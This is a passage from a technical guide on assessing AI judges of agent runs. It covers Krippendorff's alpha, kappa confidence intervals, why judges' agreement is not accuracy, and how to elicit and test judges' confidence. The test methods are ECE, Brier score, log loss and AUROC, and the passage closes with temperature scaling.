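D_o is the disagreement observed between verdicts on the same run, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the runs. For pass/fail verdicts, suppose run u has m_u verdicts, of which k_u are passes. Let n be the total number of verdicts on runs that have at least two, with P passes and F fails among them. Then

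D_o = (1/n) × Σ 2 k_u (m_u − k_u) / (m_u − 1)

D_e = 2 P F / (n (n − 1)).

Suppose three judges grade ten runs. All three pass four of the runs and fail three others. On two runs they split two to one in favour of passing. On the last run, one judge returns no verdict and the other two disagree. That makes 17 passes and 12 fails, for a total of 29 verdicts.

Each of the two split runs contributes 2 × 2 × 1 / 2 = 2 to the sum. The run with a missing verdict contributes 2 × 1 × 1 / 1 = 2. So D_o = 6/29 = 0.207, D_e = 2 × 17 × 12 / (29 × 28) = 0.502, and α = 1 − 0.207/0.502 = 0.59.

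For ratings, alpha weights each disagreement by its size. Yamauchi and colleagues used the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Basic kappa counts both disagreements equally.

Alpha can handle missing verdicts, but they can still make agreement look higher than it should. This happens if a judge tends to return no usable verdict on long or confusing runs, because the remaining runs are easier. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a small model returned no usable verdict on about 6% of runs when its reasoning mode was on.

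For two judges, alpha and Cohen's kappa are usually close. The main difference is that alpha pools the judges' pass rates, while kappa uses each judge's own. Alpha is therefore lower when one judge is much more lenient than the other. Across Norman and colleagues' 21 judges and three benchmarks, the two figures never differed by more than about 0.03.

Alpha has the prevalence problem too, sometimes in an extreme form. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) checked whether judges gave the same verdict on a chatbot's response after it was translated. One question was whether the chatbot had refused to answer, and almost none of the 300 responses, tested in six languages, were refusals. Two judges each gave the same verdict across languages 99.89% of the time, but each had an alpha of 0.00.

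If one verdict among 1,800 differs from all the others, the observed disagreement D_o and the expected disagreement D_e both equal 2/n, where n is the number of verdicts, so alpha is exactly 0. The same is true for any sample size. A third judge matched itself 99.88% of the time and had an alpha of 0.86. A judge gets that value if it labels one response a refusal in all six languages and another response a refusal in only one. A fourth judge gave the same verdict every time, so D_e was 0 and its alpha was undefined.

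If an agent succeeds on 2% of its tasks, kappa and alpha depend on a handful of runs, so it helps to report how many.

### Putting an interval on kappa

Like sensitivity and specificity, kappa needs a margin of error. The usual formulas assume independent runs, which repeated attempts at one task are not. Resampling whole tasks, a form of the method known as the bootstrap, allows for this:

1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until you have as many as you started with. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
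2. Each time a task comes up, include all its runs, with both judges' verdicts kept together.
3. Compute kappa on this new sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values is the interval.

Confidence intervals for agreement between judges are often wide. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three human raters graded 50 answers from medical AI systems. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.79 calculated by resampling whole prompts.

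A skewed pass rate also widens the interval. With 200 independent runs, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.60 to 0.80 for the kappa of 0.70 in the earlier table. For the kappa of 0.17, the interval is about −0.02 to 0.36, so those judges might agree no better than chance. If one verdict is very rare, some of the new samples may not contain it. Kappa is undefined for those samples, and it is worth reporting how often that happened.

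Comparing two kappas on the same runs involves computing both on each new sample and taking the difference. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) did this for judges of 517 coding attempts. Giving the judges relevant context about the participant raised Fleiss' kappa by 0.064, with an interval of 0.0005 to 0.134. The judges probably agreed more with the added context, but the gain could be close to zero.

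The same study avoided the prevalence problem by splitting each judge's scores at that judge's median, so that every judge passed about half the attempts. This makes judges with different scoring habits comparable, but it also hides whether a judge is lenient or strict.

### How much judges of computer use agree

In March 2026, Sumyk and Kosovan published pairwise kappas for AI judges of desktop tasks. They tested five vision-language models as judges on the benchmarks macOSWorld, Windows Agent Arena and OSWorld (which runs on Linux). Each judge read the instruction, looked at the final screenshot, answered "done" or "not done", and gave its confidence. The true labels came from the benchmarks' own checks.

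| | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy, three small open models | 0.82–0.87 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Kappa, GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Kappa, either of those with an open model | 0.61–0.69 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Kappa, between open models | 0.62–0.68 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.60–0.65 |

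Accuracy was highest on macOSWorld, and most pairs of judges also agreed most there. Sumyk and Kosovan say that every pair agreed less on the other two benchmarks, but their table has two exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaVA-v1.5 agreed slightly more on OSWorld than on macOSWorld. LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2-VL agreed more on Windows than on macOSWorld. Their kappa of 0.67 on Windows was the highest of any pair, even though they were the two least accurate judges there.

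The published tables don't include the judges' pass rates, so the differences between benchmarks are hard to interpret further. The difference between a kappa of 0.76 on one benchmark and 0.66 on another could partly reflect a different mix of passes and fails.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also old models, from 2024, and a judge that sees only the final screenshot has little evidence to use. Sun and colleagues' best judges were newer and saw more of each run. They were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 77% and 79% for the older pair on OSWorld, but their kappa with each other was also about 0.71. The runs were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but kappa alone would not have shown which judges were more accurate.

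Judges from different model families agreed almost as much as judges from the same family. Across all 27 of Sun and colleagues' judges, the average kappa was 0.709 between families and 0.731 within a family.

Sun and colleagues' human annotators agreed about as much as the best judges did. With two possible labels, the 83.3% agreement in the first round of labelling implies an alpha of at most about 0.67. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797, which must include some further adjustment.

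Agreement between a judge and a person is a different matter, because there the human label serves as the true label. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, measured this on 126 web runs. Their judge assigned one of four outcomes:

- The agent failed the task.
- The agent's answer looked right, but it never saw the evidence it needed.
- The agent saw the evidence, but its answer went beyond it.
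- The agent saw the evidence, and its answer was supported by it.

The main judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, matched the human label on 91.3% of runs, with a kappa of 0.86. Average agreement across three judges was 90.5%, with a kappa of 0.85.

That kappa is high partly because there are four labels, which makes matching by luck less likely than with two. These figures imply chance agreement of about 36%. With only pass and fail, equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 91.3% agreement would give a kappa of 0.83. The kappas of 0.86 and 0.71 don't show that Nam and colleagues' judge is better than Sun and colleagues', because one figure compares a judge with people and the other compares judges with each other, on different runs and with different labels.

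### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two judges grade the 1,000 runs of the running example, each with the same sensitivity (0.95) and specificity (0.80) as before. In the first scenario, their errors are independent. Among the failed runs, an error by one judge makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely, and the same is true among the successful runs. In the second scenario, the judges make exactly the same errors.

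| | Independent errors | Same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges right | 745 | 860 |
| One right, one wrong | 230 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 140 |
| Raw agreement | 77% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of each judge | 86% | 86% |

The judges in the second pair always agree, so the second judge adds no information. Disagreements between the judges in the first pair help locate most of the mistakes, but someone choosing between the pairs by kappa would wrongly pick the second.

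If you know each judge's accuracy and how often they agree, you can work out how often they are wrong together. With accuracies A₁ and A₂,

share of runs where both are wrong = (p_o + 1 − A₁ − A₂) / 2.

Sumyk and Kosovan don't report the share of tasks on which two judges were both wrong, but it can be estimated from their tables. On Windows Agent Arena, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had accuracies of 0.71 and 0.75 and a kappa of 0.66. If chance agreement was near 0.5, raw agreement was 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.83. The share is then (0.83 + 1 − 0.71 − 0.75) / 2 = 0.185, or about 18%. If the two judges' errors had been unrelated, it would have been 0.29 × 0.25, or about 7%.

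The same calculation for all three benchmarks gives:

| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both wrong, estimated from kappa | Both wrong if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 4% | 1% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 18% | 7% |
| OSWorld | 15% | 5% |

These figures are rough, and the 7% assumes that each judge errs equally often on successes and failures. If half the tasks failed and every error was passing a failed task, independent errors would coincide on about 14% of tasks. But chance agreement would also be higher, which would raise the estimate from kappa to about 21%. Under either assumption, the judges were wrong together more often than independent judges would have been.

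The calculation doesn't show why the judges share errors. Both received the same single screenshot, so both would miss the agent's failure to save a file. Training may also have given them similar biases. Some of the apparent shared errors may instead be mistakes in the benchmark's scripted checks.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows another way agreement can mislead. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same official rules and reference answers. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models.

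Overall, the three models agreed with each other much more than the examiners did, but the whole gap came from five answers to the third question. On ten answers to the other two questions, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. On those five, alpha among the examiners was −0.34. The grading rules didn't cover answers that reach the right conclusion but omit the deciding section of the law. On the disputed answers, two examiners gave scores of 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2.

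Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers scores close to those of the two more generous examiners, and three gave scores between those and the strict examiner's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner's scores, and not consistently. The study is small, and its main finding depends on very few answers. Still, someone who had only the models' scores would have concluded that the grading rules were clear, even though the examiners disagreed.

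An agent's task instruction can be ambiguous, for example about whether a draft email counts as a sent reply. If every judge chooses the same reading, their agreement will not show that a person might reasonably choose the other.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four language-model judges were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians they were compared with. Adding more such judges would have increased agreement, but the results would have been just as lenient.

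### What disagreement is good for

Disagreement between judges is often more informative than agreement, because opposite verdicts mean that one judge is wrong or the question is unclear. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement as a sign that the task is ambiguous or the evidence is incomplete. For example, a final screenshot may not show a background process, a hidden setting or a message that has already disappeared, so each judge has to guess.

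*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) offers some evidence for the second explanation. Two AI judges, Codex and Claude, looked for successful runs that benchmarks had wrongly marked as failures. Removing the screenshots flipped 12 of Codex's verdicts and 13 of Claude's, and lowered their kappa to 0.60. It also reduced the number of these mistakes Codex found from 14 to 8, and the number Claude found from 10 to 6. So missing evidence created some disagreements, but it also made both judges overlook mistakes, and comparing their verdicts won't always reveal that.

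Reading the disputed runs usually shows what caused the disagreement. Nam and colleagues describe two cases in which judges and people disagreed. In one, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge used a written summary of the screenshots that left out the visual details. In the other, a human annotator and GPT accepted an answer based on search results, while Qwen and Gemini required the agent to open the city's own alerts page, so a majority of the judges disagreed with the human label. Better evidence would fix the first case, while the second needs a clearer rule about what counts as success.

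Before reading any disputed runs, run each judge again. If a judge changes its own verdict, the dispute may be no more than noise.

Sun and colleagues used agreement to build a training set for their own judge model. They kept only the runs on which several strong judges agreed, about 85% of the total. This removes many doubtful labels with little effort, but it keeps errors that the judges share and leaves out the harder runs, from which a new judge would learn the most.

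In evaluation, a person can review every run on which the judges disagree, but this misses the errors the judges share. In the running example with independent errors, a person would review 230 of the 1,000 runs and correct 115 of the first judge's 140 mistakes. On Windows Agent Arena, by the estimate above, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed on about 17% of tasks. Reviewing those tasks would cut GPT-4o's error rate from 29% to about 18%, and more than a fifth of the verdicts on which the two judges agreed would still be wrong. A person should therefore also label a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree, as with scripted checks.

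## Obtaining a confidence from a judge and testing it

Comparing the verdicts of two or more judges can flag doubtful ones, but it misses errors the judges share. A single judge can also flag its own doubtful verdicts if it gives a probability with each one.

People use "confidence" to mean either the probability that the run succeeded or the probability that the verdict is right. A judge that is 90% sure a run failed gives it a 10% chance of success. With a success probability of p and a cut-off of 0.5, confidence in the verdict is p for a pass and 1 − p for a fail. The prompt should specify which one to report, because "failure, 0.9" could mean either.

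### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to obtain a confidence is to ask the judge for a verdict and a number from 0 to 100 in the same reply. This takes one call and works with any model, including those that return only text. The usual problem is that the numbers bunch near the top of the scale. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review finished code changes, and nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were close to 100%, whether or not the code worked.

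Another way is to read the probabilities of the judge's "success" and "failure" tokens. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit. If the two verdict tokens have logits s and f, then

p = eˢ / (eˢ + eᶠ).

Reading a judge's confidence from the token probabilities of its verdict takes only one call, but the provider has to reveal those probabilities, and many don't. As of March 2026, Anthropic did not reveal them for any Claude model, and OpenAI hid them for its reasoning models while reasoning was on (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026, *VERDI*). Someone also has to find where the verdict appears in the reply and add up the probabilities of variants such as "yes" and "Yes". *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for ratings from 1 to 5, pooling "two" with "2".

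The last way is to repeat the judgement at a temperature above 0 and count the passes. If 8 of 10 replies pass the run, p is 0.8. This needs only the judge's text output, but the cost grows with the number of repeats. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried 5 to 30 repeats and got the best results with 10. GPT-5.5 reading long runs with tools costs about 40 cents per judgement, so 10 repeats would cost about $4 per run.

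Asking a judge for the same verdict several times often adds little, because judges usually give the same verdict each time. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), models graded students' science answers five times each, and 89.5% of the results were unanimous. If confidence is the share of verdicts that agree, a judge that makes the same mistake all five times gets a confidence of 100%.

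### What written reasoning does to token probabilities

Most judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning has usually settled the verdict by the time they reach the verdict token. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured this on 279 replies from a fact-checking judge that could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". The probability of the chosen verdict had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In 57 replies, the judge answered "supports" or "refutes" when the correct label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of them.

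Other models also concentrate most of their probability on one verdict. Qi and colleagues found that at least 99.4% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probabilities were above 0.999 when it replied in a structured format. When GPT-4o chose the better of two answers in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), the standard deviation of its verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it.

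A formula shows where the uncertainty went. If r stands for any reasoning the judge might write, then

P(success) = Σ P(r) × P(success | r),

summed over every possible r. The token probability is P(success | r) for the one piece of reasoning that the judge happened to write. Suppose a judge would conclude that a file was saved in 70% of its replies and that it wasn't in the other 30%. The token probability would be close to 1 or close to 0 each time. Only repeating the judgement would reveal the 0.7.

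Asking for the verdict first avoids this, but it may not produce useful probabilities either. When Xu asked for a single letter, the other verdict letters had probabilities below one in ten billion. Judging a 100-step run well probably also requires reasoning before the verdict.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to ten runs:

| Stated chance of success | Runs | Successes | Share that succeeded | Gap |
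|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

With the cut-off at 0.5, the judge passes seven runs and fails three, and eight of its ten verdicts are right.

A reliability diagram plots the stated chance of success on the horizontal axis against the share of runs that succeeded on the vertical axis. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.9 and 0.2 lie below it, because the judge was too optimistic about those runs, and the point for 0.6 lies slightly above it.

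Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs. The usual method sorts the probabilities into ten bins of equal width. If bin b holds n_b of the N runs, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share that succeeded in b − average probability in b|.

For the ten runs, this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.14.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, the average probability is 0.60 and half the runs succeeded, so ECE is 0.10. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel within that bin. If each run had its own bin, ECE would be about 0.32, because each outcome is 0 or 1 and the probabilities lie in between.

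ECE also depends on the sample size. For a perfectly calibrated judge whose probabilities are spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.10 with 100 runs and about 0.03 with 1,000. You can find the chance level for your own data by drawing a random outcome for each run using the judge's stated probability, computing ECE, and repeating this a thousand times. An ECE inside the range of those values is not evidence of miscalibration.

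Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. To compute it, they sort the verdicts by confidence, keep a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence, and measure the distance between the highest and lowest totals.

Most papers compute ECE from confidence in the verdict and the share of verdicts that are right, which can hide leniency. Suppose a judge gives ten runs a success probability of 0.8, and six succeed. It gives ten others a probability of 0.2, and none succeed. Its probabilities were too high by 0.2 in both groups, so the ECE for success is 0.20. But its confidence in every verdict was 0.8, and 16 of its 20 verdicts were right, so the ECE for verdicts is 0. Both are worth computing for a judge of task success.

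### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)².

For the ten runs:

| Runs | Squared difference | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successes at 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 failure at 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 successes at 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 failure at 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
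| 3 failures at 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The total is 1.64, so the Brier score is 0.164. One confident mistake accounts for half of it.

A lower Brier score is better, but a low score does not necessarily mean good calibration. When all the runs in a group have the same probability, the score splits exactly into two parts. One is the weighted average of the squared gaps, here 0.022, which measures miscalibration. The other is the weighted average of q(1 − q), here 0.142, where q is the share of a group that succeeded. This part measures how much each group mixes successes with failures. Perfectly recalibrating this judge would therefore lower its score only from 0.164 to 0.142.

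Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The log loss for the ten runs is 0.52. If a judge gives a failed run a 0.999 probability of success, that run adds 6.9 to the sum, compared with about 1 for the Brier score. If the probability is exactly 1, the log loss is infinite. Researchers avoid this by replacing 1 with a number just below it, but the result then depends heavily on the number they choose. This matters most when the probability comes from repeated judgements, because they are often unanimous.

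### Calibrated and useless

Half of the ten runs succeeded, so a judge that ignored the runs and always stated a confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of 0, better than the 0.14 of the judge that examined them. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.25 against 0.164, because always stating the base rate θ gives a score of θ(1 − θ). Its log loss would also be worse, at 0.69.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, as in the formula that *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses:

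AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong).

A value of 1 means that every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. A judge that states the same confidence in every verdict gets 0.5.

In the example, the eight right verdicts have confidences of 0.9 (three), 0.8 (three) and 0.6 (two), and the two wrong ones have 0.9 and 0.6. Of the 16 pairs of a right and a wrong verdict, the right one has the higher confidence in 6, the same in 5 and the lower in 5. Counting ties as half, AUROC is 8.5/16 = 0.53. The judge is right 80% of the time, but its confidence barely helps to find its mistakes. Some papers instead report how well the judge's probability of success ranks successful runs above failed ones. That AUROC is 0.82 on these ten runs, so it matters which one a paper reports.

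This happens with real models too. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models in a simulated home whether their last action had brought the task closer to completion. Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence in its answers had an AUROC of 0.53. Rescaling the confidence to match the observed accuracy put every value into one bin and gave an ECE of 0.0003. The confidence was then nearly perfectly calibrated by that measure, but it was still almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

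### How the three ways compare

In August 2025, *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested 14 models on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The researchers obtained stated confidence and ten repeats for every model, and token probabilities for eight. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Accuracy, one reply | ECE, stated | ECE, ten repeats | ECE, token probabilities |
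|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 0.30 | 0.14 | – |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than repeats for 9 of the 14 models, and than token probabilities for 6 of 8. Three of the five models that did better with repeats were DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its output. All three write long reasoning, which may vary more between attempts, but two other reasoning models did slightly better with stated confidence.

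A judge's stated confidence can be better than the alternatives and still be poor. If a judge always gave its overall accuracy a as its confidence, its Brier score would be a(1 − a). By the published figures, only DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B beat that score with their stated confidence. For the other 12 judges, average accuracy estimated from a labelled sample would give a better Brier score than stated confidence.

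The results for the weakest models should be treated with caution. Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time, although guessing between two answers would give 50%. The paper doesn't explain this low accuracy, which inflates the model's reported ECE of 0.74.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues published a similar comparison in March 2026, with seven open models and more than 22,000 student answers. Each judge decided whether an answer met one item of a marking scheme. Average ECE was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for five repeats and 0.235 for token probabilities. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE on all three datasets, for both small and large models.

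The judges rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted each score c to (c − 1)/9. An 8 therefore becomes 0.78 instead of 0.80. This difference slightly favours an overconfident method but is far too small to explain the gap.

All three methods ranked verdicts poorly, with average AUROC between 0.54 and 0.66 in every condition. For the larger models, token probabilities ranked verdicts slightly better than stated confidence on two of the three datasets, despite their worse ECE. A method with a worse ECE may still be the better starting point, because rescaling can repair ECE but can't improve the ranking. The weak ranking also limits how many verdicts can be accepted without review. When at most 5% of accepted verdicts could be wrong, only 19.5% of verdicts could be accepted, even for the best combination of model and dataset.

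Radharapu and colleagues found that neither stated confidence nor repeats was consistently better calibrated. On a large set of human preferences, Llama 70B had an ECE of 0.12 with stated confidence and 0.23 with repeats. For Qwen 32B, the figures were 0.19 and 0.08.

They also found that easy test sets make overconfident judges look well calibrated. One judge built on Llama 8B had an ECE of 0.007 for stated confidence on RewardBench, where judges are usually right, and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. A judge that always gives 95% confidence looks calibrated on any test set where it is right 95% of the time, so its ECE on someone else's benchmark is weak evidence of how well calibrated it will be on your runs.

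Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the answer improves stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) argues that it does. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-80B and found that the reasoning version had a lower ECE on long chemistry answers but a higher one on both sets of short answers.

Token probabilities can still be useful for some tasks. On seven in-house checks, such as grammar and factual accuracy, Qi and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.995 for GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities. On three public datasets, the AUROCs ranged from 0.37 to 0.52, so in the worst case the judge tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Their method uses signs of error in the judge's written reasoning, such as steps that contradict the verdict or quotations that aren't in the source, and it reached 0.72 to 0.91 on the same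 public datasets. It needs labelled examples but no further model calls.

### Confidence about agents' runs

Those studies asked judges about short texts, but an agent's run is longer and harder to check. Kaddour and colleagues tested reviewers on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each reviewer read a finished code change written by an agent with the same underlying model as the reviewer, explored the files, and stated the probability that the change was correct.

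| Reviewer | Average stated chance | True success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC here measures whether successful changes received higher probabilities than failed ones. With 100 tasks, none of the three is clearly better than guessing.

Telling the reviewers to start by looking for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the new prompt lowered the probabilities given to working and broken code by almost the same amount, so it made the reviewer more pessimistic without making it better at telling them apart. Rescaling the original probabilities reduced ECE further, to 0.01, but left the ranking as poor as before. Even a perfectly calibrated reviewer would usually have an ECE above 0.01 on 100 new tasks, so the rescaling may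 have been fitted to the same tasks it was tested on.

Newer models are still overconfident, but some are much better at giving correct judgements higher confidence than wrong ones. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested eight current models on 100 household tasks each. After each run, the model listed which requirements it had met and stated the probability that the list was exactly right. ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.35, and AUROC from 0.69 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.86 for GPT-6.1 Terra. The models assessed their own runs and had a text record of the state of visible objects, so a judge that sees only video may do worse.

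The probabilities of the tokens an agent writes during a run are a poor substitute for a judge's confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that they were the weakest predictor of a run's success among the signals it compared.

### Checking a published Brier score

Sumyk and Kosovan asked their five judges of desktop tasks to state a probability of success, because some of the models don't expose token probabilities. The table gives the Brier scores they reported, which range from 0.058 to 0.167. The numbers in brackets, explained below, are not from their paper.

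| | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.058 (0.045) | 0.091 (0.145) | 0.074 (0.115) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.063 (0.055) | 0.099 (0.125) | 0.081 (0.105) |
| InternVL-2 | 0.097 (0.075) | 0.142 (0.155) | 0.118 (0.140) |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.112 (0.090) | 0.159 (0.170) | 0.134 (0.160) |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.105 (0.065) | 0.167 (0.160) | 0.141 (0.135) |

Sumyk and Kosovan conclude that the confidence of GPT-4o and Claude is more reliable. Part of this advantage reflects their higher accuracy, since the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

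A published Brier score can be checked against the accuracy reported with it. The check here is the author's own and assumes a threshold of 0.5, because the paper uses a threshold to turn probabilities into verdicts but doesn't state its value.

With that cut-off, a wrong verdict puts the probability on the wrong side of 0.5, so its squared error is at least 0.5² = 0.25. A judge with accuracy a therefore has a Brier score of at least (1 − a)/4. GPT-4o's accuracy on Windows was 0.71, so its minimum is 0.0725, and the reported 0.091 is possible but only slightly higher. Even if GPT-4o had been completely certain of every right verdict, its average confidence in the wrong ones could not have been above 0.56. Nearly all its errors would need a confidence close to 0.5, which is odd because other studies find that stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale.

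The numbers in brackets are a stricter minimum, (1 − a)/2, which applies to any judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time at every level of confidence, including any calibrated judge. If a share q of the verdicts at some level are right, their average score is at least q(1 − q), which is at least (1 − q)/2 when q is at least 0.5. Eight of the 15 reported scores are below this minimum, all of them on Windows and OSWorld. To score that low, those judges would have to be wrong more often than right at some level of confidence.

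A different cut-off could explain this. If the judge had to state at least 0.9 for a pass, a successful run given a probability of 0.85 would count as a wrong verdict but add only 0.02 to the Brier total. The judges may also have given verdicts that didn't match their probabilities, or the calculation may contain an error.

The margins of error are also inconsistent with the paper's definition of them. The paper reports GPT-4o's score on Windows as 0.091 ± 0.006, where 0.006 is defined as the standard deviation of the squared differences across tasks. With the cut-off at 0.5, 29% of those differences are at least 0.25, so the rest must average 0.026 or less to give a mean of 0.091. The standard deviation is therefore at least 0.10, about 17 times the reported figure. The 0.006 could be a standard error of the mean, but that would require roughly 290 tasks or more, and the paper doesn't give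 the number of tasks. The probability, verdict and true label for each task would settle both questions.

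## Correcting a judge's confidence with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can often correct a judge's probabilities when they are consistently too extreme. It adjusts the probabilities the judge has already given, using a single number fitted on runs with true labels, so the judge needs no retraining or new prompt.

Temperature scaling is easy to confuse with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Both divide a model's scores by a number, but sampling temperature applies to every word as the model writes, while temperature scaling applies once, to a finished probability.

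### Dividing the log-odds by one number

The method works on log-odds. If a judge gives a run a success probability p, the log-odds are

z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

They are 0 at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. If you have the logits s and f of the "success" and "failure" tokens, z is simply s − f. The procedure is then:

1. Convert each probability to log-odds.
2. Divide by a positive number T and convert back: q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).
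3. Try many values of T on the labelled runs and keep the one that gives the lowest log loss.
4. Measure calibration on labelled runs that played no part in choosing T.

A stated 0.99 has log-odds of ln 99 = 4.595. At T = 2 this becomes 2.298, or a probability of 0.91. At T = 3 it becomes 1.532, or 0.82. Values of T above 1 move every probability towards 0.5, and values below 1 move it away:

| Stated probability | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
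|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Suppose a judge gives 100 runs a 0.99 probability of success and 80 succeed, then gives another 100 runs a probability of 0.10 and 30 succeed. The log loss is 0.847 at T = 1 (no change), 0.586 at T = 2, 0.557 at T = 3 and 0.563 at T = 4. It is lowest near T = 3.1, which changes 0.99 to 0.81 and 0.10 to 0.33. A single temperature can't match both observed success rates exactly, but ECE falls from 0.195 to about 0.02.

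That 0.02 is optimistic, because it was measured on the same 200 runs used to choose T. When labels are scarce, cross-fitting avoids this problem and still uses every label. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, split their labelled items into five parts, fit the correction on four, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until every item has a probability from a correction fitted without it. With agents' runs, all attempts at one task should go into the same part.

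*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al.) introduced temperature scaling as a way to calibrate classifiers and tested it on networks that classify images and documents. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one 110-layer image network from 0.165 to 0.013. Although it adjusts only a single number, it did better on most of the image tests than the more flexible corrections in the paper.

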